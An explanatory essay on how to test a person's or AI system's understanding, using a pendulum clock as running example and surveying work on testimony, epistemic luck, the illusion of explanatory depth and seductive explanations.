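McCoy proposes measuring a person's degree of understanding by her ability to solve problems. Problems suit this purpose because, by definition, the solver doesn't already have the answer. When a scientist solves one, her success shows that her theory has the resources to solve it and that she has the skill to use them. A learner likewise needs both an adequate explanation and the skill to use it, so her failure can come from a lack of either. If every learner fails the same question about the clock, the explanation may have left out something they needed. If only a few fail, they probably haven't grasped the explanation.

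There is a good case for comparing degrees of understanding instead of passing or failing people. *Is Understanding Reducible?* notes that the standard for understanding why humans affect the climate may be lower in a school class than at an academic conference. But which of two people understands it better doesn't depend on the setting. Comparisons also let us trace small improvements to particular things a person has learned. An examiner could therefore judge an explanation by comparing a learner's understanding before and after hearing it.

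### What a right answer is evidence of

Any such test relies on performance, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about how performance relates to understanding. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, divides theories into two main families. In model-based theories, understanding is something inside the person or machine, such as a mental model of how the clock's parts affect one another, while in ability-based theories it is what the person or machine can do. Either kind of theory can add a requirement about how the model or ability came about, or about conscious experience.

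Their example is a pair of computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances. EQUATION multiplies half the strength of gravity by the square of the time. This formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on one test, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. A scientist who thinks understanding is performance on the test will say LOOK-UP understands falling better. One who cares about what is inside the program will choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

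LOOK-UP illustrates an old objection to testing understanding by performance. If a table of stored answers can pass the test, passing cannot be the same as understanding. The philosopher Ned Block used a system of look-up tables to make a similar point about intelligence. A defender of ability-based accounts can reply that LOOK-UP lacks the relevant ability, which we can show by asking both systems about a time that isn't in LOOK-UP's table, since only EQUATION will answer.

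This reply needs a little strengthening, because someone may be able to answer a question with a new number without understanding the explanation. Suppose the table has entries for two and three seconds, and we ask about two and a half. If we ignore the air, an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 in three. Someone with no idea why things fall could take the average, 31.9 metres, which is close to the correct 30.6. But averaging would give her the wrong answer to a question about the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. This is called a transfer question, meaning one that differs from everything in the explanation and that a learner can answer only by applying what the explanation taught.

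Human memory is also limited. A learner could memorise how much the clock loses at each of ten temperatures. But if the questions also vary the material of the rod, the position of the nut and the strength of gravity, with ten possibilities for each, she would need to memorise 10,000 answers. Two more such variables would make it a million. Someone who does well on questions drawn from that range has almost certainly not memorised the answers. This argument is weaker for an AI system, which can store far more. It also doesn't rule out a short rule of thumb, such as "half a second a day for each degree", which covers every temperature but is useless once the owner has turned the nut.

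A problem for model-based accounts is that a model is of little use if it doesn't affect what a person does. Chen and colleagues suggest we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed she had the law stored in her head. But it is also possible to perform well with a bad model. They mention an AI system that learned from taxi journeys and predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

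On both families of accounts, an examiner has to infer understanding from a learner's answers. Right answers are only indirect evidence of what is in the learner's head, which is what matters on a model-based account, and only a sample of what the learner can do, which is what matters on an ability-based one. The examiner therefore needs varied questions that a learner with a poor model would probably get wrong.

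### Turning abilities into questions

In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson propose four kinds of test for AI systems, all of which can also be used with people. They illustrate the tests with an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits and has built-in delays.

The simplest ability is prediction, which can run in any direction. An AND gate, for example, is a component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. We can ask a learner for the output given the inputs, or for the inputs given an output of 1. Backward questions need care because they may have several right answers. An OR gate outputs 1 when either or both of its inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs could produce that output. A learner may also understand the circuit well but be poor at reasoning backwards.

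In a test of goal achievement, the learner has to produce a particular result. She might have to set one of the circuit's outputs to 1 before a deadline, while she controls only two of the three inputs and can watch the third. She has to work back from the goal and allow for the circuit's delays.

To explain something, a person must pick out the causes that matter. If one input of an AND gate has been 1 all along and the other has just become 1, a good explanation of the change in output mentions the input that changed. Bieger and Thórisson recommend asking for more detail and then less, to find out whether the answers come from a compact model or memorised statements. They also suggest changing the situation, for instance by asking a tennis player how she would play in almost no gravity.

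The last kind is re-creation, in which the learner builds the thing from new materials or designs something that behaves the same way. Someone who understands logic gates can make an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates. A NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. She reverses both inputs, feeds them to the AND gate and reverses its output.

Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding might pass some of these tests, but think it unlikely to pass all four. That is plausible, though they had not tried the tests on anyone. Hills's list already covers two of the four kinds, prediction and explanation. The other two, goal achievement and re-creation, are useful additions because a learner can show these abilities without putting them into words.

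The table below shows how each of these abilities applies to the clock. In this example, the learner has heard why the clock loses time in summer and knows what the nut does. An examiner would still have to decide how many questions to ask and how to score them.

| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | "Warmth lengthens the rod, so the clock loses time." Which step is missing? | A longer pendulum takes longer to swing. |
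| Restate it | Explain to a ten-year-old why the clock is slow in August. | Any wording that connects warmth, length, swing and hands. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | A hot week has lengthened the rod. What will the clock do? | Lose time. |
| Find the reason for the conclusion | The clock was right in spring and now loses five seconds a day. Nobody has touched it. Why might that be? | The room is warmer, so the rod is longer. |
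| Draw a conclusion in a similar case | The owner moves the clock to an unheated hall for the winter. What happens? | The rod shrinks and the clock gains time. |
| Find a reason in a similar case | A clock with a wooden rod loses almost nothing in summer. Why? | Wood must lengthen much less than steel when it warms. |
| Follow changes through a causal map | The room cools and the owner lowers the bob. Does the clock gain or lose? | Cooling speeds it up and lowering the bob slows it down, so it depends on which effect is larger. |
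| Reason without calculating | The owner sets the clock right in spring and leaves it for a year. Roughly how does its error change? | It falls behind during the summer and makes up time in the winter. |
| Alter a mental picture | You learn that a heater keeps the inside of the clock's case at a constant temperature. What changes in your account? | The room's temperature no longer affects the pendulum. The rest stays the same. |
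| Choose between explanations | A friend blames damp summer air instead of warmth. How could you find out who is right? | Warm the room without making it damper, and see whether the clock slows. |
| Achieve a goal | Make the clock keep time in July without cooling the room. | Turn the nut to raise the bob. |
| Re-create | Brass lengthens more than steel. Use both to design a pendulum that keeps its length all year. | Let the steel carry the bob down as it lengthens, and arrange the brass to push it up by the same amount. |

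## What can be passed on by telling

A learner who can answer the questions about the clock usually owes something to whoever explained it. How much the explainer gave her, and how much she had to work out alone, affects whom an examiner should examine. If an explainer can pass on understanding like a fact, the learner may depend on the explainer for it, as we depend on a stranger who tells us the time of a train. If she has to produce it herself, an examiner may be able to judge it without knowing anything about the explainer.

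Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of learning something because someone tells us, in or out of court. Both sides of this debate accept that testimony can pass on knowledge, but they disagree about whether it can pass on understanding.

### Why understanding might have to be first-hand

Myles Burnyeat thought that testimony cannot pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes his example of a schoolboy who accepts that certain statements prove a theorem. The boy can know this on good authority and still not see how the statements are connected. Burnyeat calls seeing the connection "something one can only do for oneself". Linda Zagzebski agrees, and thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it.

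Grimm compares this to giving someone a corkscrew in pieces. If you asked for a corkscrew at a dinner party and got a handful of parts, you would think it was a joke. The more assembly the recipient has to do, the less it seems that she was given the thing itself.

Alison Hills has a different reason, which follows from her list of abilities. If understanding includes being able to draw conclusions about new cases, it is partly a skill, and people usually need practice as well as explanation to learn a skill such as swimming or riding a bicycle. *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti 2020) lists another argument for the standard view, that understanding takes more mental work than knowledge does.

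### Cases where one word is enough

Grimm used to accept Burnyeat's conclusion but now thinks that philosophers reached it by considering only difficult subjects, such as quantum mechanics. If you arrive late for a meeting and someone asks why, you can say "Traffic" and they will understand why you are late. Similarly, when an announcement at Paddington Station in London blamed a passenger's illness for the delay to Grimm's train, everyone on the platform understood the delay.

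Grimm argues that even if the passengers understood very little, they still had some understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. They could now rule out a strike, a terrorist attack and faulty equipment, and they could add details later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu similarly argues that knowing a cause already brings a low degree of understanding, so if telling someone the cause gives her knowledge of it, it gives her that much understanding too.

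"Traffic" works as an explanation because the person at the meeting already knows how traffic makes people late, whereas "faulty wiring" did little for the boy whose house burned down because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) says that the new information fits into connections the listener has already grasped. For example, a baseball pitcher may deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base. An experienced fan who hears that the next batter is weak sees the point at once, but a newcomer who hears the same thing still has to work out how the rules make this a sensible trade. Boyd therefore distinguishes what is easy for almost anyone to understand from what is easy for a particular person with the right background.

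### Whether the arguments survive

I have to grasp a connection for myself, but this doesn't show that understanding differs from knowledge in whether it can be passed on by telling. Hazlett points out in *Understanding and Testimony* that nobody can believe anything for me either, and testimony still gives me knowledge. Gaining knowledge from testimony also requires some work by the listener. In Grimm's example, someone who doesn't know the two technical terms in "phonemes can take variant allophones" learns nothing from being told it.

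This answers Burnyeat's argument as he states it, but the listener still has to do more work to gain understanding than to gain knowledge. The boy understood every word his father said, which was enough for him to know that the wiring caused the fire but not to understand why it did.

Hazlett replies to the argument from skill that abilities are results of understanding and not parts of it. For example, you can predict what a climate policy would do because you understand why the climate is changing. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in abilities will reject this. Hazlett's other reply, that some abilities need no practice, doesn't depend on that dispute. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test how done meat is by comparing it with the muscle at the base of the thumb. When you touch the tip of your index finger to your thumb, the muscle feels like rare meat, and it gets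 firmer as you add the other fingers. You can use this test the first time you cook a steak. But as with "traffic", the instruction adds one piece to abilities you already have, in this case pressing things and comparing how they feel.

The argument from effort is the weakest. If you come home to a torn pillow and find the dog chewing a scrap of it, you understand what happened without effort, while learning a single fact from an expert can take a lot of work.

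Zagzebski also suggests that we may hold what we understand in maps, diagrams and models as well as in sentences, which would make it hard to pass on by stating facts. Hazlett answers that telling people things involves more than stating facts, because an explainer can point to a picture or draw a comparison, and the listener can ask questions and raise objections.

Philosophers still disagree most about whether a speaker can pass on understanding of a whole subject. In *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding*, Emma Gordon argues that a speaker cannot plausibly give a hearer such understanding in the way she can give knowledge. Greco thinks that long enough testimony could in principle pass on systematic knowledge of causes. In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl hold that a speaker can transmit understanding, but under very different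 conditions from those for knowledge.

Grimm says that whether telling can pass on understanding depends on how well prepared the learner is, which seems right. The same words may give an expert understanding and a beginner only a fact, so anyone grading an explanation has to say whom it is for. An explainer with entirely new ideas also has a harder job than one who says "traffic". Number theorists knew the outline of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours, but they could not yet explain why its hardest step works.

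### Whether it matters where the explanation came from

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that once a learner has grasped a correct explanation, its source matters much less for understanding than for knowledge. He imagines a woman who has read a book about how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Her beliefs on the subject are all true, and she can answer any question about it from memory. But most other history books may have been wrong, and she may have had no reason to choose this one. Kvanvig thinks she might then lack knowledge, because knowledge requires a non-accidental connection between mind and world. She would still understand, because understanding depends on having true information and seeing how it fits together. He thinks even a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turned every falsehood in a bad book into a truth would understand.

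Duncan Pritchard thinks Kvanvig's example fails to distinguish two kinds of luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with two standard cases. In the first, you see a rock shaped like a sheep and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. You have made a mistake, but your belief happens to be true because a real sheep is standing behind the rock. Pritchard calls this intervening luck. In the second, you see a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. You have made no mistake, but you could easily have been looking at a fake. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. He holds that both kinds prevent knowledge but only intervening luck prevents understanding.

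On this view, the Comanche reader understands if she happened to pick the one reliable book on the shelf, but not if her book was a collection of rumours that all happened to be true. Likewise, you understand why your house burned down if you happened to ask the real fire officer among the impostors, but not if you asked an impostor whose made-up story happened to be correct.

Grimm rejects the split and argues that in both versions of the Comanche case, a person has either both knowledge and understanding or neither. Rohwer and Morris go further than Pritchard towards Kvanvig's view. Rohwer suspects that the impostor case seems convincing only because everything the listener learns comes from one bad source. She thinks someone who pieces together an explanation from several sources, some good and some bad, can understand even if intervening luck plays a part. Morris argues that the reader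 of the rumour book may understand its subject even though its author doesn't.

An example of Jennifer Lackey's, which the encyclopedia adapts, supports part of Morris's view. Stella is a creationist who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it reliably and to the highest professional standards. Her students plausibly come to understand it, so an explainer doesn't have to believe an explanation for others to learn from it. But professional standards keep Stella's lessons accurate, so her case doesn't show that students could also gain understanding from a teacher who was guessing.

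### What people say about lucky learners

These arguments start from what it seems natural to say about a case. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, tests what people do say in five experiments, including the one with the exploding chestnut. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a character knew or understood something. The table compares their ratings of understanding for each lucky story with those for an ordinary version of it.

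| Story | Where luck came in | Ratings of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A woman sees a hammer blow shatter a chestnut | The heat of the anvil would usually have burst it first | No significant change |
| A woman hallucinates the same blow | Her hallucination happens to match what is really going on | Much lower, near the middle of the scale |
| A man can explain Mercury's orbit | Lightning in a swamp created him, beliefs included | Slightly lower |
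| A woman learns about the Comanche from an accurate book | Someone else took the inaccurate one she was reaching for | No significant change |
| A woman learns about the Comanche from a drugged author | He hallucinated everything in the book, and it happens to be true | Lower |

None of the experiments supported Kvanvig's claim that luck undermines knowledge more than it undermines understanding. In the two Comanche experiments, participants were more willing overall to say that the reader had knowledge than that she had understanding. When the author had hallucinated the book, participants rated the reader's understanding lower, but their ratings of whether she "knows the history" did not fall significantly.

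The ratings for understanding fit Pritchard's distinction fairly well. People ignored the luck of picking the right book but cared when the author had no contact with the facts. They disagreed with him about knowledge, which they readily attributed to the woman who picked the right book. The samples were small, between 46 and 154 people. The first experiment excluded almost half of its participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, although including them did not change the pattern. Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out that they measured what people say about a learner, not whether people would trust or defer to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence from this and a later study as mixed on whether understanding is compatible with luck.

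An explainer we have no reason to trust is more like the impostor or the drugged author than the one good book on the shelf, because what it tells us may not depend on the facts, even when it is true.

### Losing trust in the teacher

A learner may later hear something that makes her doubt her teacher. Suppose a mechanic tells her how much oil her engine holds, and she then hears, wrongly, that he makes things up. She should no longer be sure of the figure, and many philosophers would say that she no longer knows it. But Dellsén holds that if she has grasped a correct explanation of how the engine works, the misleading report doesn't take away her understanding. Hills also holds that such evidence threatens understanding less than it threatens knowledge.

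Hazlett says that when you believe something on a speaker's word, you would drop the belief if you stopped thinking the speaker credible. You can refer anyone who challenges you to the speaker for the evidence, and you can blame the speaker if the belief is false. Hazlett finds that all of this can be true of understanding too. If I accept your account of why something happened only because you seem to know the subject, I should give it up when I learn that you don't.

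Dellsén and Hazlett may both be right about different parts of an explanation. In the clock example, the learner can confirm with a weight and some string that a longer pendulum takes longer to swing. She can also see for herself that if each swing moves the hands a fixed amount, slower swings will make the clock fall behind. Nothing she learns about the explainer should shake her confidence in either point. But she may have only the explainer's word that steel lengthens when it warms, or that this rod is steel. If she stops trusting the explainer, she should doubt those claims, and therefore also doubt that the warm weather made this clock slow, although she still sees how it could have.

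How much a reader has to take on trust varies with the subject. A mathematician who has followed every step of a proof from the axioms no longer has to trust the person who showed it to her. Readers of Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof still have to trust its thirteen unproved statements. The Comanche reader has to trust even more, because she cannot check by reasoning alone that any of the events took place.

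### Testing the learner in place of the teacher

When a learner has grasped a connection for herself, an examiner can test her and ignore the explainer. If she can work out what the clock will do in a situation the explainer never mentioned, the explainer's honesty does not matter.

Two people who heard the same correct story about a fire, one from a real officer and one from an impostor who guessed, could give identical answers to every question about it. If Pritchard is right, only the person who heard it from the officer understands, and no test of what they learned about the fire will reveal the difference. Both could use the story equally well to prevent another fire, so the difference doesn't matter for most practical purposes. It does matter if they go back to the same person for another explanation, because the impostor is unlikely to guess right again.

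When the learner still depends on the explainer's word, testing her is only part of the check. Suppose the explainer has falsely told her that the rod is brass, which lengthens more than steel. She may reason correctly from this and still predict too large an error for the clock. An examiner who compares her answers with the explainer's account will mark them correct. The examiner will find the mistake only by timing the clock or examining the rod.

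Hazlett's description suggests that the examiner can find the statements that need this kind of check by asking the learner what she would stop believing if she found out that the explainer was unreliable. Someone then has to confirm those statements by observation or from an independent source. If nobody can, the examiner needs a way to get honest answers from an explainer she doesn't trust.

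## Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

Asking a learner whether she now understands is the easiest way to test an explanation, but her answer depends mostly on her sense of understanding, the feeling that something now makes sense. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability to draw correct conclusions about what depends on what, and the feeling as a fallible sign of that ability. For example, a customer may feel sure that he understands his pendulum clock but be unable to say what would happen if he raised the bob. The ability can also occur without the feeling, as when a clockmaker corrects clocks all day without any feeling of insight.

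When people misjudge how well they understand the way things work, they usually overestimate their understanding. A fallible sign can still be useful if its errors are small or cancel out, but these errors mostly don't cancel out.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale, described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one could explain how something works until one tries. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Ylikoski both describe the procedure:

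1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, says that the training used a crossbow, with words and pictures showing what a person at 1, 4 and 7 would know about it.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next, and rated themselves again.
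4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read a short but thorough account by an expert, and rated once more how much they had known at the start.

The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. The first drop came before anyone had shown them a correct answer, so trying to explain was enough to cause it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, based on two of the original studies, that the ratings dropped by 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to below about two thirds of the first ratings.

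People judged other kinds of knowledge much more accurately. Their ratings fell little or not at all for facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil therefore don't attribute the illusion to general overconfidence.

They suggest four causes. The first is that we confuse what we can see with what we know. While the owner of a pendulum clock is looking at the pendulum, the weight and the hands, she feels that she knows how they are connected. The second is that we confuse levels of explanation. She knows that the pendulum sets the pace and assumes that she knows how, though she may never have heard of the toothed wheel and rocking lever that let the hands move one step per swing. The third is that explanations have no obvious end, so it is hard to tell whether we have a complete one. The fourth is that we rarely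 explain how things work, so we have little experience of failing to explain them.

The last two causes help explain the difference between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge. You can check whether you know the capital of Peru by trying to say it. You have probably cooked pasta and told a friend what happened in a film, so you know how well you did. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, question the conclusion Rozenblit and Keil drew from this difference, and look instead at how people process relations.

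The word "understand" causes some of the trouble too, because it can mean knowing how to use something or knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want only instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. The clock's owner might truthfully say that she understands it because she can wind it and set the hands. An examiner can avoid this confusion by saying which kind of understanding she means, but we will see that people still lower their ratings even when she does this.

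### Borrowed confidence

People may also count other people's understanding as their own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described unfamiliar natural phenomena to participants without explaining them. Participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not yet understand it. This happened only when the scientists' explanation seemed available to participants, and not when the scientists were said to be keeping it secret.

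If this is right, the illusion should be smaller where people think nobody understands much. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field* (Zeveney and Marsh, 2016) tested this with mental disorders, which participants thought society understood less well than devices. About 50 people rated how well they understood devices before and after trying to explain them, and another 49 did the same for disorders. Both groups lowered their ratings, but the ratings for disorders started lower and fell less. People who thought society understood an item well also tended to rate their own understanding of it higher. However, this correlation remained after they had tried to explain the item, so it doesn't show that borrowed confidence causes the illusion.

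Their second experiment is more useful to an examiner. A hundred people rated their understanding of eight disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half then explained each disorder, and half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained but hardly changed (2.97 to 3.02) among those who listed. So a learner who recites everything she remembers from a lesson may remain as confident as before.

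### What a lower rating measures

Later researchers found the illusion in many other groups and on many other topics; Candice Mills and Keil found it in children. It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures, because most of these experiments compare one rating with another rather than with a score.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked online participants to rate how well they understood six items, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Ratings fell even for the items people had not explained. If explaining a zipper only revealed gaps in what people know about zippers, their ratings for helicopters would have stayed the same. In the third experiment, the items came from three different fields, and people who had explained one thing, such as a speedometer, lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms.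 In the second and third experiments, some people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the average ratings before and after.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item they had explained | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| The items they had not explained | 3.99 → 3.45 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
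| All six items, after copying a text | no such group | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

In the last two experiments, the instructions defined "understanding" as being able to give an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish. People still lowered their ratings, so the word's ambiguity can't fully explain the drop.

The people who had copied a text also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, their drop was about half as large as the drop among those who had explained something, and in the third it was nearly as large as the drop for the explained item. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from rating oneself twice. Meyers and colleagues mention research showing that people often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves. But earlier experiments had usually found no drop in their comparison groups, as with Zeveney and Marsh's listers, so it is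 uncertain how much of the usual effect comes from repeated rating.

Wilson discusses another possible explanation, regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people answer again. This doesn't seem to explain the overall drop well, because it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, leaving the average roughly unchanged.

Wilson also found that when participants explained some devices, their ratings of how well they understood other devices fell even more than their ratings for the ones they explained. Some of the drop lasted a week, even for devices they had not seen before. So when a learner rates her understanding of a clock at 5, part of that rating probably reflects how knowledgeable she feels in general. An examiner could lower it by first asking her to explain how a helicopter works, without changing what she knows about clocks.

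A lower second rating may also be inaccurate. Adults can often grasp an explanation without being able to repeat it, so someone who writes a clumsy account of how the clock works may conclude that she understands less than she does.

Losing confidence in their understanding may also change people's opinions less than psychologists once hoped. In 2013 Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work. According to the abstract, as quoted by Kling in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people then thought they understood the policies less well and took more moderate positions on them. Giving reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in three preregistered studies. Explaining again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it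 did not make their positions more moderate. The drop in felt understanding is therefore the more dependable result.

### Felt and measured learning

Participants in most of these experiments were judging what they had picked up about zippers or policies over many years. There is little sign that people judge better when they have just heard an explanation and the material is fresh. Ylikoski cites a large body of research showing that it is hard to get people to judge accurately how well they have understood a text. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* likewise describes overestimating what one has learned as the norm. Physics videos may encourage this, because a viewer who has followed what happens on the screen can easily assume that she has also understood why it happens.

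To find out whether a feeling of understanding is wrong, we have to compare it with a test. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues did this in 2019 with an introductory physics course at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to one of two kinds of class on the same material. In one, an experienced teacher gave a polished lecture, and in the other, students worked on the problems in small groups before the teacher went through the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. Those who had worked on the problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

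This is a more serious problem than people rating themselves too highly. If everyone overrated their understanding by one point, an examiner could subtract it and still see which of two explanations had worked better. At Harvard, the ratings would have led her to choose the wrong one. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of solving problems as a sign of poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of good learning. Being easy to listen to is one of several features that can make an explanation satisfying without making it better.

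Chatbots could make this worse, since they give fluent answers to almost any question and are nearly always available. The evidence so far is indirect. In a 2015 study that Zeveney and Marsh describe, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had people search the internet for explanations. Afterwards, they were more confident that they could explain other things, which they had not looked up. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* also suggests that confidence rises when an explanation is available, even if nobody has read it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues from findings like these that illusions of understanding will grow as AI systems make information easier to get. It adds that people may trust an authority to know more than it does, or mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

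That is a reasonable prediction, but search engines and chatbots differ in ways that could matter. A person using a search engine has to choose between sources and combine what they say, which may show her what she doesn't know. A chatbot does this work for her, though it can also quiz her if she wants. To measure the illusion, a researcher would have to ask people what they think they have learned from a chatbot, then test them without it.

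### Whether the feeling discredits understanding

Philosophers distrusted the feeling of understanding long before psychologists measured it. Carl Hempel kept understanding out of his theory of explanation for this reason. The philosopher J. D. Trout went further in 2002. According to Ylikoski, Trout argued that the sense of understanding often comes from overconfidence and is therefore a very unreliable guide, so philosophers of science should give up the notion of understanding altogether.

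Ylikoski thinks Trout's evidence was weak. Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations, and relied on the claim that people have a general bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists have criticised on theoretical and methodological grounds. Rozenblit and Keil's results would have been better evidence, because they concern explanations in particular and don't depend on a general bias.

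But even with better evidence, Trout's conclusion would not follow. Henk de Regt replied that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for scientific understanding. His criterion is whether a scientist can see a theory's consequences without calculating, which doesn't depend on what she feels. An unreliable feeling is a reason not to rely on the feeling, but it doesn't show that understanding doesn't exist. Hempel's worry also applies to the feeling and not to the ability to see consequences.

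Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion, and in some ways are worse placed than Keil's participants, who could compare their answers with an expert's. A scientist working on an open question has no expert account to compare hers with. Journals have detailed guidelines for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. She also depends on colleagues in other fields whose understanding she isn't competent to judge, and who have reasons to exaggerate it.

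Ylikoski lists seven ways scientists might overrate their understanding. One is to confuse understanding a theory with understanding the thing it describes. An economist may spend years learning the mathematics of a model and become very good at working out what follows from it, but to show that she understands the economy, she has to make correct predictions about it or answer questions about why it behaves as it does. Scientists may also confuse how strongly they believe a hypothesis with how much it explains. Or they may collect facts about what led up to an event and assume that each one adds to the explanation, even if it doesn't bear on their question.

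Ylikoski calls these hypotheses and found little research that tested them. A later study by Fisher and Keil, reported by Gaviria and Corredor, fits them. People with university degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday things such as Wi-Fi. So training may give people more confidence as well as more knowledge. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) also mentions recent views that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose understanding is coarse and full of gaps. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on one another's understanding.

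Ylikoski's remedy is to make explanations more explicit, so that other people can find the gaps. One method is to write an explanation as an argument in which the conclusion has to follow from the premises. Someone who does this for the slow clock will notice that she needs the premise that steel expands when it warms. But this method won't expose a circular explanation, or one that hides a gap behind a vague word. Another method is to state the contrast, by asking why the clock loses time in summer and not in spring, rather than just why it loses time. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) also recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before they collect data, and formal modelling, in which they state a theory in mathematics. Heck points out that every explanation is incomplete, so even a good one should be open to refutation.

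### What the feeling is good for

Nobody has time to understand everything completely, so we need a signal for when to stop looking for explanations. According to Ylikoski, Keil suggests that the sense of understanding is this signal. It also gives us the confidence to try things, and when we lack it, we know not to tamper with something like the inside of a clock. The pleasure of satisfying our curiosity encourages us to go on learning, which is one of the reasons people do science.

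A learner who wrongly feels that she understands will stop asking questions too early, and may also stop listening to people who know more. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, told people what either professional economists or members of the public thought about an issue such as trade with China. People moved towards the economists' view no more than towards the public's. But if they had first tried to explain how something worked, even something unrelated such as how a helicopter takes off, they moved further towards the economists' view. This is an improvement if the experts are right, but a learner who has just lost confidence could also be easier to mislead if the explainer is wrong or dishonest.

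"I don't understand" is usually a more useful answer to an examiner than "I understand". People overestimate their understanding more often than they underestimate it, and learners who are lost can often point to the step where they got lost, which tells the examiner what to ask about next. But the examiner shouldn't use the answer to grade the explanation, because the Harvard students who learned more felt that they had learned less.

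An examiner who wants to know how far to trust a learner's judgement can ask for an answer and a confidence rating together. For example, she might ask, "Will the clock gain or lose if we move it to a cold hall, and how sure are you?" A learner who is wrong but unsure will probably check the answer, while one who is wrong and certain will not. The examiner would miss this difference if she marked only the answer.

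## What makes a bad explanation attractive

Smooth delivery, as in the Harvard lecture, is only one feature that can make people overrate an explanation. We call an explanation seductive if people find it satisfying because of features unrelated to whether it is right.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several features that make an explanation attractive. People tend to prefer longer explanations and ones that mention more causes. They also like explanations that give a purpose even where there is none, such as the idea that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. An empty label can also make an explanation more attractive. For example, someone could say that a pendulum clock runs slow in August because of "seasonal retardation", which only means that it runs slow in August.

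Psychologists have looked especially closely at one more feature, irrelevant information about the brain.

### The 2008 experiment

In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings and asked them to rate explanations of each. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of these items, on the "curse of knowledge". In the study described, people read a list of facts that about half the population knows and guessed how many others would know each one. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it.

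The good explanation was that people have trouble leaving their own point of view, so they project their knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves. This is circular because it only restates the finding. The researchers also wrote a second version of each explanation, which added that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe that are involved in self-knowledge. The addition identifies roughly where in the brain something happens, but doesn't explain why knowing a fact should distort our guesses about other people.

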